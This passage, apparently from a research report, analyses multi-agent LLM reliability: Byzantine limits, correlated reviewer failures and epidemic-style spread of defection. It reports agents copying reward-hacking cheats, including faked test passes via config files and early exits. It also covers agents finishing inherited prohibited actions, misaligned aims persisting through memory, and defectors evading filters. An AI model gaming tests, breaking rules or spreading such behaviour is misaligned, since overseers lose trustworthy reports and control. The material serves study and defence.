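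When agents hear from only some of the others, the filter can prevent agreement even if no agent defects. For example, the company's twelve workers might form two teams of six, with each worker hearing from its own team and one member of the other. One team proposes 10 hours and the other 20. With f set to one, every worker discards the only outside value it receives as an extreme, so the teams never move closer together.

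Anand and Pappas give the condition that rules this out. For any set of up to f possible defectors, and any two separate groups of the remaining agents, at least one group must have a member that hears from at least f + 1 agents outside its group, not counting the possible defectors. If all those outside values are higher than the group's own, the filter can discard only f of them, so at least one remains and pulls that member's value towards the others.

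### What language-model agents do when asked to agree

The theorems show that a suitable procedure exists, but language-model agents told only to reach agreement do not necessarily follow one. In the number game described earlier, Berdoz and colleagues found that even with no defectors, Qwen3-14B agents reached valid agreement in only 67.4% of runs, and the smaller Qwen3-8B agents in 15.8%. Across both models, the rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. Telling Qwen3-14B agents that defectors might be present lowered their rate of valid agreement from 75.4% to 59.1%.

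Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four defectors to eight loyal Qwen3-14B agents, with 25 runs for each number. They report that even one defector made the success rate collapse. Almost all the failures were blocked decisions rather than corrupted ones. A suitable procedure would have succeeded in most of these tests, because eight loyal agents with up to three defectors satisfy the 3f + 1 condition and the defectors could not send different messages to different peers.

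The rule for ending the game probably contributed to the blocked decisions. Two-thirds of all agents, defectors included, had to vote to stop. If the defectors refused, six of the eight loyal agents had to vote to stop when there was one defector, and all eight had to when there were three or four. In those larger groups, one hesitant loyal agent could keep the game going until time ran out. The defectors were told to prevent agreement and had no reason to steer the group towards a particular wrong number, so the rarity of corrupted decisions is weak evidence about a defector that wants a specific bad release to go out.

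Anand and Pappas tested whether an MSR filter helps. Fifteen loyal agents had to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50 while a varying number of defectors tried to prevent it. The agents ran on Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model from 2024, and saw only the proposals from the previous round. A run succeeded if all the loyal agents ended with the same number, whatever it was. With fifteen loyal agents, the 3f + 1 condition allows up to seven defectors, but two were often enough to prevent agreement. The table shows the share of successful runs at three settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are.

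| Temperature | 2 defectors, no filter | 2 defectors, filter | 4 defectors, no filter | 4 defectors, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

Each figure comes from only ten runs, so chance may explain some of the differences between the unfiltered results, but the filter's effect is too large to be chance. With six defectors and no filter, the agents failed in every run, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

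The filter also worked when Anand and Pappas set it to guard against six defectors but there were only four, two or none. That would be useful to an operator who knows only an upper limit on the number of defectors. With no defectors, the filter raised agreement from 60% to 100%. An agent that discards the six highest and six lowest of fifteen proposals has only three left to consider, so the filter probably helps partly by simplifying the task.

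The filter kept working even with more defectors than the theorem allows, largely because these defectors were easy to counter. They had instructions to propose numbers near the ends of the range, which the filter removes, and they did not know that the loyal agents were using it. Anand and Pappas note that a more sophisticated adversary could evade the filter by proposing numbers inside the loyal agents' range.

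### The claim of six malicious agents in seven

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, November 2025) reported a system that works with six malicious agents out of seven, whereas a majority vote among seven withstands at most three. The experiment measured something different from what the theorems describe, so its result does not contradict either limit.

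The "malicious" agents were weaker models that made honest mistakes. In one version, the loyal agent was GPT-4o-mini and the other six were GPT-3.5-turbo, both from before 2025. Zheng and colleagues chose ten questions per task that the stronger model tended to get right and the weaker one wrong, and counted a round as a success if the group's answer was correct. Even so, when all seven agents could communicate directly, 70% of their answers to the mathematics questions, or 4.9 out of seven, were right before they exchanged messages. At most one of those came from the loyal agent, so the six "malicious" agents were right at least 65% of the time.

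In a second, more impressive version, only one of the seven agents had the right answer at the start, and all seven had it at the end. This version used a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity and estimates whether its answer is correct. Zheng and colleagues had trained the probe on questions with known answers. The agents adopted the answer with the highest estimated confidence, so the probe served as an outside check that could identify the one correct answer. The probe also needed access to the internals of every agent, including the malicious ones.

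The result does not conflict with the theorems, which concern cases where no such judge exists. A general cannot work out alone what order the commander gave his colleague, whereas a model that is good at mathematics can solve a school problem without asking anyone. The case of six defectors in seven also cannot test agreement among loyal agents, because it has only one loyal agent.

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) showed in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* that the system is also vulnerable to real defectors. They had malicious agents submit bad answers and claim complete confidence in them. In one test, seven agents, one of them malicious, worked on problems from a mathematics competition. When all the agents were connected to one another, the share of right answers fell from 61.9% before discussion to zero afterwards.

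In a method proposed by Lee and colleagues, each agent scores its neighbours' answers itself, so it doesn't have to trust their stated confidence. It discards up to F of the lowest-scoring answers that also score below its own, where F is the number of bad neighbours it guards against, and revises its answer using the rest. On the same competition problems, the share of right answers fell only from 61.4% to 58.6%. The method needs more computation, because seven agents over six rounds make 91 calls to a model. It also depends on the agents' judgement, since an overconfident agent may discard the answers that would have corrected it.

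Another test used a much stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for four loyal agents against three malicious ones. Each loyal agent solved every problem before the discussion, but afterwards the loyal agents' accuracy fell to 10% under the system of Zheng and colleagues and 93% under the new method. If the agents had voted without talking, the right answer would have won every time by four votes to three. When each agent can solve the task alone, discussion gives defectors a way to influence loyal agents and may bring little benefit.

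Some systems withstand a malicious majority by adding an explicit judge. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, tested groups of two loyal and three malicious agents. Every agent starts with a credibility score, for example 0.5. After each question, the judge rates the group's answer between −1 and 1, and the system multiplies each agent's score by

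1 + (learning rate × the agent's contribution × the rating).

With a learning rate of 0.5 and a contribution of 0.4, an answer rated −1 cuts the agent's score from 0.5 to 0.4. The system then gives less weight to agents with low scores.

On school mathematics, the scores raised accuracy from 65% to 75.5% with Qwen2.5 agents and by 20 points, to 43%, with Llama 3.2 agents, though the two gains came from different communication structures. With Mistral agents, accuracy on research questions fell by 7 points in one structure. All these models are from before 2025. The method also relies on a trustworthy judge, because a defecting judge could ruin the scores of every loyal agent. A defector could also earn a high score on easy questions and lie only on important ones.

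An assessor who reads that a system tolerates a majority of defectors should therefore ask who or what checks the answers. If a program can test the code, one honest solution may be enough. But when the agents have to decide what happened on a server that only one of them could see, there may be nothing to check the answer against, and then the limits of three and two defectors apply in full.

### When all the reviewers fail together

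Even a vote with a trusted counter is only as good as the independence of its voters. Suppose each of the seven reviewers fails 5% of the time, independently of the others. A majority fails only when at least four of them do, which happens about 0.02% of the time. Now add a common cause that makes all seven fail together 1% of the time. If c is the chance of the common cause and p the chance that a majority fails independently, the total is

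c + (1 − c) × p,

which comes to about 1.02%, more than 50 times as high. The usual ways of making a vote safer barely change this figure.

| Panel | Majority fails, no common cause | Majority fails, with common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 7 reviewers, 5% failure rate each, 1% common cause | 0.02% | 1.02% |
| 21 reviewers, 5% failure rate each, 1% common cause | about 1 in a billion | 1.00% |
| 7 reviewers, 2.5% failure rate each, 1% common cause | 0.001% | 1.00% |
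| 7 reviewers, 5% failure rate each, 0.5% common cause | 0.02% | 0.52% |

Tripling the number of reviewers or halving their individual failure rate barely reduces the panel's risk of failure, but halving the probability of the common cause nearly halves it. The common cause is also easy to overlook when testing reviewers one at a time. In the first row, it accounts for only about one in six of each reviewer's failures but 98% of the panel's.

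The Byzantine limit has the same weakness, because a common cause can make every member faulty at once. Castro and Liskov assume that members fail independently. An MSR filter can make the error worse. If a shared fault leads five of the seven reviewers to propose 100 hours while the other two propose 20 and 22, the filter discards the two sensible values and returns 100.

Agents that run on the same model tend to make the same choices. In one Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for a branch of code. In another, agents wrote short fiction on any subject they liked, and several of them, in more than one run, called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In a repeated game that rewards cooperation, Anthropic found that the agents all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time, which lowered everyone's score.

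Agents that behave alike can overload a system even if none of them means any harm. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a shared system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. Many wrote programs that contacted the system 30 times a second to get their own jobs in. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. The behaviour might have been tolerable if only one agent had done it.

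These experiments show that copies make similar choices, but they do not measure how often copies make the same mistake. No choice of branch name is wrong, so agreement on one is little evidence of how many security flaws two reviewers would both miss. Anthropic also expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and will not all run on Claude models. It still expects many agents in the same situation to behave more alike than people would.

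Using models from different companies should make reviewers less likely to fail together from a common cause. Suppose one model family fails as a whole while the others stay sound. If the seven reviewers come from three families in groups of three, two and two, losing the largest group leaves four reviewers, enough for a simple majority but not for the company's quorum of five. Releases can continue after the loss of any one family only if no family supplies more than two reviewers, so the company would need at least four families.

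Agents from different makers can still make the same mistakes, though. Engineers have long tried something similar with ordinary software, having separate teams write their own versions of the same program so that one bug does not affect more than a third of them. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020), another review of Castro and Liskov's work, warns that this is difficult and not always effective, because developers tend to make similar mistakes.

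The company can measure how often its reviewers miss the same flaws by planting known ones. With the figures above, each reviewer would miss about 60 of 1,000 planted flaws, counting both its own failures and the common cause. Two reviewers would have about 4 misses in common if they failed independently, and about 12 with the 1% common cause.

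## Whether defection spreads from one agent to the next

When one agent recruits others to defect, they fail one after another rather than all together, as they would from a common cause. Experiments from 2026 show that current agents copy one another's rule-breaking, sometimes after a single example. Models differ widely in how readily they copy it, and a model that resists one kind of defection may copy another kind most of the time.

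### The contagion model

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, use an epidemic model to describe how defection spreads between agents. An agent is susceptible while it is loyal and has had no contact with the defection. It becomes exposed when it reads a defector's message, file or code. If it then behaves the same way, it has adopted the defection, and its own output can expose others. It recovers if it notices the problem and stops, or if someone isolates or resets it. Recovery gives no lasting immunity, because a reset agent can read the same material again.

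An agent can defect without any contact with another defector. If each decision has a probability p of being a defection, the chance of at least one defection in n independent decisions is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Suppose p is 1 in 10,000 and each agent in the 20-agent company makes 500 decisions a week. The company has a 63% chance of at least one defection each week. A large deployment is therefore likely to have defections even if each agent rarely defects, so the damage depends on how the other agents respond.

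The reproduction number, R, is the average number of agents that one defector recruits while most others are still loyal. In the simplest version of the model,

R = contacts × adoption,

where contacts are the agents that a defector exposes before it recovers, and adoption is the probability that each of them follows. With 6 readers and 10% adoption, R is 0.6. The first defector recruits 0.6 agents on average, those recruit 0.36, and so on. The sum 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … is 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5 defectors including the first. When R is above 1, each generation is larger than the last and an outbreak can grow.

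| Readers per defector | Adoption | R | Expected defectors in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10% | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 30% | 0.9 | 10 |
| 6 | 30% | 1.8 | No fixed limit |
| 19 | 10% | 1.9 | No fixed limit |

If each defector has 6 readers and each reader has a 30% chance of defecting too, successive generations average 1, 1.8, 3.2, 5.8 and 10.5 defectors, which add up to more than the 20 agents in the company. An outbreak is still not certain, because the first defector has a 12% chance of recruiting nobody (0.7^6). In a large population, the spread would die out by itself about 19% of the time.

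Faster recovery reduces the number of contacts. If the company stops a defector after it has reached three readers instead of six, R falls from 1.8 to 0.9. The shared record increases the number of contacts, because all 19 other agents read it. A note there brings R to 1 at an adoption rate of only 1 in 19, about 5.3%.

### What the model leaves out

In a real system, agents' contacts overlap. Two defectors may write to the same agent, which can join them only once, so the simple formula overestimates the spread in a small or tightly connected group. But repeated exposure makes an agent more likely to defect. An agent that has a 10% chance of following each note, independently, has a 27% chance of following at least one of three.

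The formula also treats all agents as alike. If a defector reaches six agents but three of them run on a model that never copies a defector, 30% adoption among the others gives an R of 0.9 instead of 1.8. For mixed systems, Wu and colleagues replace the single number with a table that lists, for each type of defector, how many agents of each type it recruits, and they calculate R from the whole table.

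A common cause can be mistaken for contagion when many agents defect at about the same time. Wu and colleagues therefore treat R as something an operator has to estimate for each deployment. R also does not account for a group that never changes its own behaviour and wears down the rest by persistence.

### One accepted cheat

The largest test of recruitment concerns reward hacking, in which an agent passes an automated check by exploiting a flaw in the check instead of doing the work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. That total counts an agent once for every round in which it submitted work, so there were fewer separate agents. About four in five ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

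Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would always fail it. The instructions forbade agents to bypass the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and told them to abort and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. A cheating agent wrote code that returned the expected wrong answer, which counts as defection because it broke an explicit rule.

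In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. A program labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not.

Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was empty and there was nobody to copy. Vaid traced most of the difference to a sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When agents working alone were given this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not given it.

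In live teams, 94% of agents who saw an accepted cheat in the team's record cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Part of this gap may arise because a problem that tempts one agent to cheat will probably tempt its teammates as well. Vaid avoided this difficulty in later experiments by planting the record and varying only its contents. The table shows the share of agents who cheated in one of these experiments, with 78 agents for each figure.

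| Model | No cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A single example of cheating raised the cheating rate by 52 percentage points for gpt-5.6-luna, 77 for gpt-4.1 and 41 for gpt-5.6-terra, and two further examples added at most 10 points. These increases are a better measure of how much cheating spreads than the raw rates are, because many gpt-5.6-luna agents would have cheated without any example.

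In another experiment, 48 of 84 agents copied a cheat that a real agent had written, but only 11 of 84 copied one written by the experimenters. Tests that use artificial examples could therefore underestimate how far a real defection would spread.

### Rejecting a cheat does not remove it

Most agents copied the cheat even without a label marking it as approved by the system. Vaid had expected this approval to be the main reason agents copied, and the label did have some effect. The figures below are for gpt-5.6-luna. The last row comes from the second of two experiments, and the other rows come from the first.

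| What agents saw with the cheat | Agents who cheated |
|---|---|
| "Accepted" label and the sentence on how acceptance works | 81 of 84 |
| The sentence, but no label | 74 of 84 |
| The label, but no sentence | 68 of 84 |
| Neither | 54 of 84 |

Reversing the approval afterwards reduced copying but did not stop it. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record also showed that an audit had overturned the approval and penalised the cheater. Most agents also copied a cheat that the record labelled "rejected" from the start.

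In a more realistic version, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 workers who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated (34%). This result is harder to interpret than the others because Vaid lists no comparison group of workers who saw no cheat. Depending on the instructions, between 6% and 44% of agents cheated when they had no cheat to copy.

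Vaid offers two explanations, and the evidence supports both. First, agents may take an accepted cheat as permission, which would explain why the sentence about acceptance caused cheating even among agents who had seen no example. Second, the teammate's code shows other agents how to pass the faulty test, which every honest solution fails. Rejecting the cheat removes the permission, but agents can still see the method. Vaid has not yet tested the obvious remedy of removing the rejected code from the record.

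### Whether the habit carries over

Agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem were more likely to cheat on the next, mostly if they stayed in the same conversation. Within one conversation, 70% of them cheated on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a new agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

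A reset is much less reliable when the defector writes its aims into its memory. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether misaligned behaviour could pass this way from one session of an agent to the next. When the first session had an unrestricted misaligned prompt, the later session took misaligned action in 58% of runs across ten models, from 21% with Claude Opus 5 to 85% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the first prompt described only values or a persona, with no objective, the average was 18%. Rates were lower for more harmful objectives. These results plausibly differ from Vaid's because an agent that has merely used a shortcut has little reason to tell its successor about it. In the contagion model, an agent that is reset but keeps its memory may not have recovered.

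### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid also tested whether cheating could spread beyond the agents that first saw the cheating code. Each of 12 networks had 256 positions. The agent in each position worked on one problem over five rounds and saw the previous round's code from six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted honest agents always submitted correct code. The record did not show whether code had been accepted.

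On the first of two problems, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Cheating reached 34% in networks with random links and 26% in those where an agent's neighbours were also linked to each other. This fits the idea that overlapping contacts slow the spread of cheating, but the experiment had little statistical power to detect the difference.

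For the second problem, Vaid reports 3,055 agents, which corresponds to about 764 agents in four networks after excluding repeated rounds. No agents cheated except those planted to do so, even though the planted cheaters were as visible as before. The reproduction number therefore depends on the task as well as on the model and the network.

It would be a mistake to use 44% as the adoption rate in the formula. With six neighbours, that would give R = 6 × 0.44, or about 2.6. But the 44% describes agents with at least one cheating neighbour, and some had several. If an agent has m cheating neighbours and follows each with independent probability a, it cheats with probability

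1 − (1 − a)^m.

If each of these agents had two cheating neighbours, a result of 44% would mean an adoption rate of 25% per contact and an R of 1.5. With three cheating neighbours each, the rate would be 18% and R would be 1.1.

The figure also differs from a true adoption rate because some agents would have cheated without an example, an agent that cheated in several rounds counts each time, and a quarter of the positions held planted agents, which nobody could recruit. The rise from 11% to 30%, or about 40% growth per round, measures the speed more directly, but it still includes agents that began cheating on their own. Some of these may have cheated because they saw honest code fail. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none when the record was empty.

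### When honest warnings work

Honest agents could slow the spread by speaking up. In half of the conditions on the first problem, the 64 planted honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty. After three rounds, 12% of agents in those networks cheated, compared with 30% where the honest agents stayed silent.

Warnings worked best before the system had approved the cheat. When agents could see an unlabelled cheat, one warning in the team chat cut the number of cheating agents from 54 to 18 out of 84. In another experiment with unlabelled cheats, the number fell from 61 to 12 out of 80 after one warning and to 2 after two. But when the record labelled the cheat "accepted", 82% of agents still cheated after a warning, compared with 20% after the same warning about an unlabelled cheat.

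An honest agent also had far more influence when it warned others through the chat than when it left a note in the record. A note above the agent's own code had almost no effect, and 78 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 81 without it. In the 20-agent company, a worker that finds a broken test would do better to message its colleagues than to leave a comment beside its code.

### Models that copy and models that do not

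Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat, so it wasn't honest merely because it failed to understand the trick. Every OpenAI model in the study cheated more after seeing an accepted example. But Claude Opus 5.5 was the only Anthropic model Vaid tested, and another study ranked the two companies' models very differently.

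In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to cheat on coding problems. One defector, based on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, usually added a configuration file that made failing tests appear as passes. The other, based on Gemma-3-12B, usually ended the test program before it could record a failure. Fourteen other models then each saw three, five or ten of a defector's passing solutions to other problems before writing their own.

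The table shows how often some of the models used a trick to pass the tests after seeing ten solutions from the Qwen defector. The last column covers only problems on which the model's first attempt failed. The model then received the test output and could try again for up to eight rounds.

| Model | Cheated on first attempt | Cheated later, after a failed first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 17.9% |
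| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 80.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 24.9% |

On first attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 copied far more than GPT-5.5. The two studies don't strictly contradict each other, because no commercial model appears in both. Their instructions also differed: Vaid's agents had an explicit rule against cheating and permission to abort, whereas Hu and colleagues told the models only to solve the task and that the tests would run automatically. Without a written rule, an operator might not classify the copying as defection. The company that made a model is evidently a poor guide to whether it will copy. GPT-5.5's later attempts also show that a model can avoid copying in a single trial but still copy after a failure.

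Some models may have resisted only because they could not reproduce the cheat. How often a model copied a cheat also depended on its form. Claude Opus 4.7 copied the configuration file in 84.9% of its first attempts, but copied the Gemma defector's cheat, a bare command to quit, in only 18.6%. Hu and colleagues suggest that the file looked like an ordinary part of the test setup, while the command had no apparent connection with the problem.

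### Why hard tasks help a cheat to spread

Hu and colleagues also built six-step chains in which the original defector taught only the first agent, and each later agent saw passing solutions from the one before it. Honest solutions generally diluted the cheats on the full set of problems, but cheating persisted in several chains and grew in some when the problems were ones that a model solved honestly no more than half the time.

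Their mathematics explains the difference. Let x be the small share of cheats among the passing solutions that one agent hands to the next, and suppose the next agent looks at k of them. The chance that exactly one of the k is a cheat is about kx. If the agent copies a single cheat with probability θ, cheats make up about kxθ of its attempts. Honest successes make up a share u. Among the solutions that pass, the new share of cheats is therefore about kθx/u, and each step multiplies the share by

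kθ/u.

Suppose an agent sees five solutions and, when one of them is a cheat, copies it 10% of the time. On easy problems, which the agent solves 90% of the time, the share of cheats in the shared work is multiplied by 5 × 0.1/0.9 = 0.56, so cheating fades. On hard problems, which it solves 30% of the time, the factor is 5 × 0.1/0.3 = 1.67, so cheating grows. This factor has the same threshold of 1 as the reproduction number, although it describes the share of cheats rather than the number of recruits.

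The cheat changed as it spread. In chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents that began with the Gemma defector, later agents buried the command to quit inside normal-looking code and added comments that justified it. The justifications became more common and more persuasive with each step. Hu and colleagues then showed other models ten examples from either the original defector or the sixth agent. Qwen3-235B cheated in 15.6% of its solutions after seeing the original defector's examples and in 87.1% after seeing the sixth agent's. For Claude Opus 4.7, the share rose from 18.6% to 43.8%. A test that uses only the original version of a defection could therefore miss a later version that spreads more easily.

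Defection also spread from one role to another. Every model that carried out plans written by the Qwen defector, which had been trained to write code rather than plans, cheated at least occasionally. Several coordinators also gave more work to a cheating agent than to an honest version of the same agent, because the cheating agent's test record looked better. The coordinators did not cheat themselves, but giving a defector more work puts it in contact with other agents more often.

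A separate reviewer agent reduced the number of cheats that reached the final product, sometimes almost to zero. Most reviewers let more cheats through when they knew the code had passed the automated tests, and the strictest reviewers rejected some genuine solutions.

### Taking over unsafe work

Agents can also inherit a defection halfway through a task. Wu and colleagues built RogueHandoff-20, a set of 20 simulated jobs such as approving a software release or recovering a cloud service. In each, an agent could inspect the situation, take a harmful action the rules prohibited, or resolve the problem safely.

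A version of Qwen-27B with weakened safeguards began the harmful job by making the necessary checks and requesting the prohibited action. Wu and colleagues froze the job before the action took place. They inserted this history into another agent's context as if it were that agent's own earlier work, and told it only to continue. A protected log recorded whether the agent carried out the action. For comparison, each agent also did a normal version of the job and received the same harmful request directly.

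Across the four main test configurations, agents caused harm in 0–5% of normal tasks and in 40–95% of tasks with an inserted unsafe history. They caused harm more often with the inserted history than when given the harmful request directly, by 5 to 45 percentage points. An agent that refuses a harmful request may therefore still finish the same job if it appears to have started it.

Wu and colleagues ran every job only once per condition in each configuration, so 5% is one job out of 20. More importantly, they supplied the first defection and the contact themselves and did not test whether the recipient would pass the behaviour on, so they did not observe an outbreak. Their percentages approximate the adoption rate under strong exposure. Estimating spread would require multiplying that rate by the number of contacts, which the percentages do not include. In a separate audit, they looked for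 accidental communication paths between test runs, which is relevant to the number of possible contacts.

An agent might also treat a colleague's message differently from its own apparent history. Vaid found a small difference, with 84 of 84 agents copying a cheat presented as a teammate's work and 72 of 84 copying the same cheat presented as their own earlier attempt. That result comes from coding tests, so it doesn't show how agents would respond to a colleague's unfinished harmful action.

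### The case that spread is easy to stop

By 2024, researchers had shown that malicious prompts could copy themselves from one agent to another. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied a subtler version, in which an agent persuades others to adopt an idea and pass it on. They concluded that the risk is real but currently limited.

A language model wrote candidate messages, kept those that spread best, and rewrote them over many generations. In one test, a single agent with such a message tried to convert five others working on a shared coding project. Benign ideas, such as a passion for protecting whales, spread more easily than harmful ones. A message about the supremacy of AI over humans converted Gemini 3 Flash agents, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 resisted it.

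A second test measured whether an idea could survive a long chain of contacts. Agents met in pairs and lost the conversation afterwards, so the idea lasted only if the agent hearing it saved it to a file. Agents that saved it to a file in their standing instructions passed it on in 55% of meetings, compared with 17% for agents that saved it elsewhere. Since 88% used the standing instructions, the average was about 50%. At that rate, an idea could spread if each agent met more than two others.

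Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to those instructions made agents almost completely immune. The warning still worked when Papadopoulos and colleagues evolved new messages to defeat it, and warned agents often persuaded infected ones to delete the idea. Agents that already had tasks were also harder to convert, mostly because infected agents became distracted and forgot to pass the idea on. In a copy of the AI social network Moltbook, messages alone never spread successfully. On the real Moltbook, the researchers found several attempts but no clear success.

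This is good evidence that operators can stop recognisable self-copying messages with little effort, but weaker evidence about defections that arise during ordinary work. All the messages were generated by one method, and Anderson suggests that the result may partly show how hard it is to simulate ideas that would really emerge and spread among agents. Reminders do not always help, either. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) found that agents drifted towards anti-social behaviour after competitive games, especially against malicious opponents, and that repeating their system prompt often made the drift worse.

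A cheat in shared code can spread without persuasion because it solves the immediate problem of the agent that reads it, and that agent exposes others to the cheat by submitting its work. Vaid's agents copied such a cheat despite a written rule that prohibited exactly that behaviour. An agent's resistance to one kind of spread may also reveal little about its resistance to another. Gemini 3.1 Pro strongly resisted the self-copying messages of Papadopoulos and colleagues and described them as unsafe, so an assessor who tested it only with suspicious messages would have put its adoption rate near zero. Yet it was among the most frequent copiers of cheats in the experiments of Hu and colleagues.

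## When a fixed minority changes what the whole population does

An agent may copy an accepted cheat after a single exposure, because the cheat solves its problem whatever other agents do. Other habits, such as using a particular file format or label for a finished task, are useful only when most agents share them. A single agent that departs from such a habit has almost no effect. But a larger group that never gives up its own alternative can make a few agents switch, and each switch makes others more likely. Researchers call such a group a committed minority, and the critical mass is the smallest share of committed agents that makes the rest of the population switch.

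A simple model shows how abrupt the change can be. Suppose ordinary agents meet partners at random, and each does whatever at least three of its last five partners did. If a share x of the whole population shows the new behaviour, the chance that at least three of an agent's last five partners showed it is

g(x) = 10x³ − 15x⁴ + 6x⁵.

If a share p of the agents is committed, the population settles where x = p + (1 − p) × g(x). The results below are for a population of 10,000 in which only the committed agents show the new behaviour at the start.

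| Committed agents | Other agents that follow at any one time |
|---|---|
| 500 | about 12 |
| 1,000 | about 100 |
| 1,600 | about 710 |
| 1,700 | all 8,300 |

The critical mass in this model is about 16.5%. Most agents keep to the old behaviour when the minority is just below that size, but none do when it is just above. In the contagion model, by contrast, a single defector can start an outbreak, however large the population. In a group as small as the 20-agent company, a run of chance meetings could tip the population early, so a calculated threshold is only a rough guide.

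### The naming game

Researchers usually study tipping with the naming game, in which agents try to agree on a word. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had language models play it, mostly in groups of 24. The game works like this:

1. Every agent starts with an empty memory.
2. A program picks two agents at random. Each chooses a word from the same short list without seeing the other's choice.
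3. If the words match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
4. Each agent's memory records both words and the result. It holds only the last five games, so the oldest one drops out.
5. The program picks another pair, and the game continues.

The prompt instructed agents to maximise their own points and did not mention that they belonged to a group. With all four models, groups still settled on a single word. When choosing between two words, Llama 3.1 70B agents almost always repeated a word that had just succeeded and switched to their partner's word after a failure.

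The groups also had preferences that their members did not show at first. Llama 3.1 70B agents with empty memories chose between the letters Q and M almost evenly, but all 40 groups settled on M. The preference appeared only once agents had a history of mixed results, so testing single agents without a history would have missed it. Flint Ashery and colleagues call the option that groups favour "strong" and the other "weak".

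The experiment to measure the critical mass started with groups that already agreed on one word, with every agent's memory full of successful games. Committed agents that always used the other word were then introduced. The table shows how many it took to overturn each word.

| Model | Group size | To overturn the weak word | To overturn the strong word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 1 (2%) | 6 (13%) |
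| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 0 | 10 (42%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 11 (46%) | 16 (67%) |

All four models are from before 2025. The often-quoted range of 2% to 67% reflects differences between the two words as well as between models. The 2% figure comes from a slightly different test, with a memory of three games and only three runs. The zero means the group abandoned the weak word without any committed agents.

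Older work gives narrower ranges. Flint Ashery and colleagues cite a critical mass of between 10% and 40% in theoretical models and about 25% in controlled experiments with people by Centola and colleagues (2018). The 10% figure comes from a 2011 model by Xie and colleagues, in which agents keep a list of acceptable words instead of a record of recent games. Estimates from real societies go as low as 0.3%.

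In the 20-agent company, 10% would be two agents, 25% would be five and 67% would be fourteen. An assessor cannot take a critical mass from the literature because it depends on the model the agents run on, what they do now and what the minority is pushing them to do instead.

### Why hubs matter

In those experiments any agent could meet any other, which is rare in real deployments. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed agents on networks where each could play only with its neighbours. They simulated the agents without querying live models, using policies that earlier researchers had extracted from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4. A policy is a table that gives the probability of each word for every possible memory, and a program can use it to simulate populations of up to 100,000 agents.

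The agents played with eleven pairs of words, such as "she" and "he", on four kinds of network. In one, every agent could meet every other. In another, each agent had exactly four neighbours. In the other two, each agent had at least four neighbours, but the number varied, more in one network than in the other. In the more varied one, agents averaged 8.6 neighbours, and a few hubs had up to 100.

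The network affected how populations reached agreement even without committed agents. With three of the four models, populations on sparser networks took longer to agree, up to twelve times as long. For two pairs of words, the network also changed which word won. In populations of 100,000 GPT-4o agents, "she" won every run when all agents could meet, but "he" won every run when each had four neighbours. With one pair, Llama agents never agreed when all could meet but always did with four fixed neighbours. That benefit disappeared when the neighbours kept being reshuffled.

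Passaro and colleagues measured critical masses only in populations of 10,000 agents. Each critical mass is the smallest committed share that made the population switch in at least half of 200 runs, measured to within 100 agents. The table gives the medians for the two uneven networks across all models, word pairs and directions of change.

| Position of the committed agents | Most uneven network | More even network |
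|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 2.6% (260 agents) | 6.4% (640 agents) |
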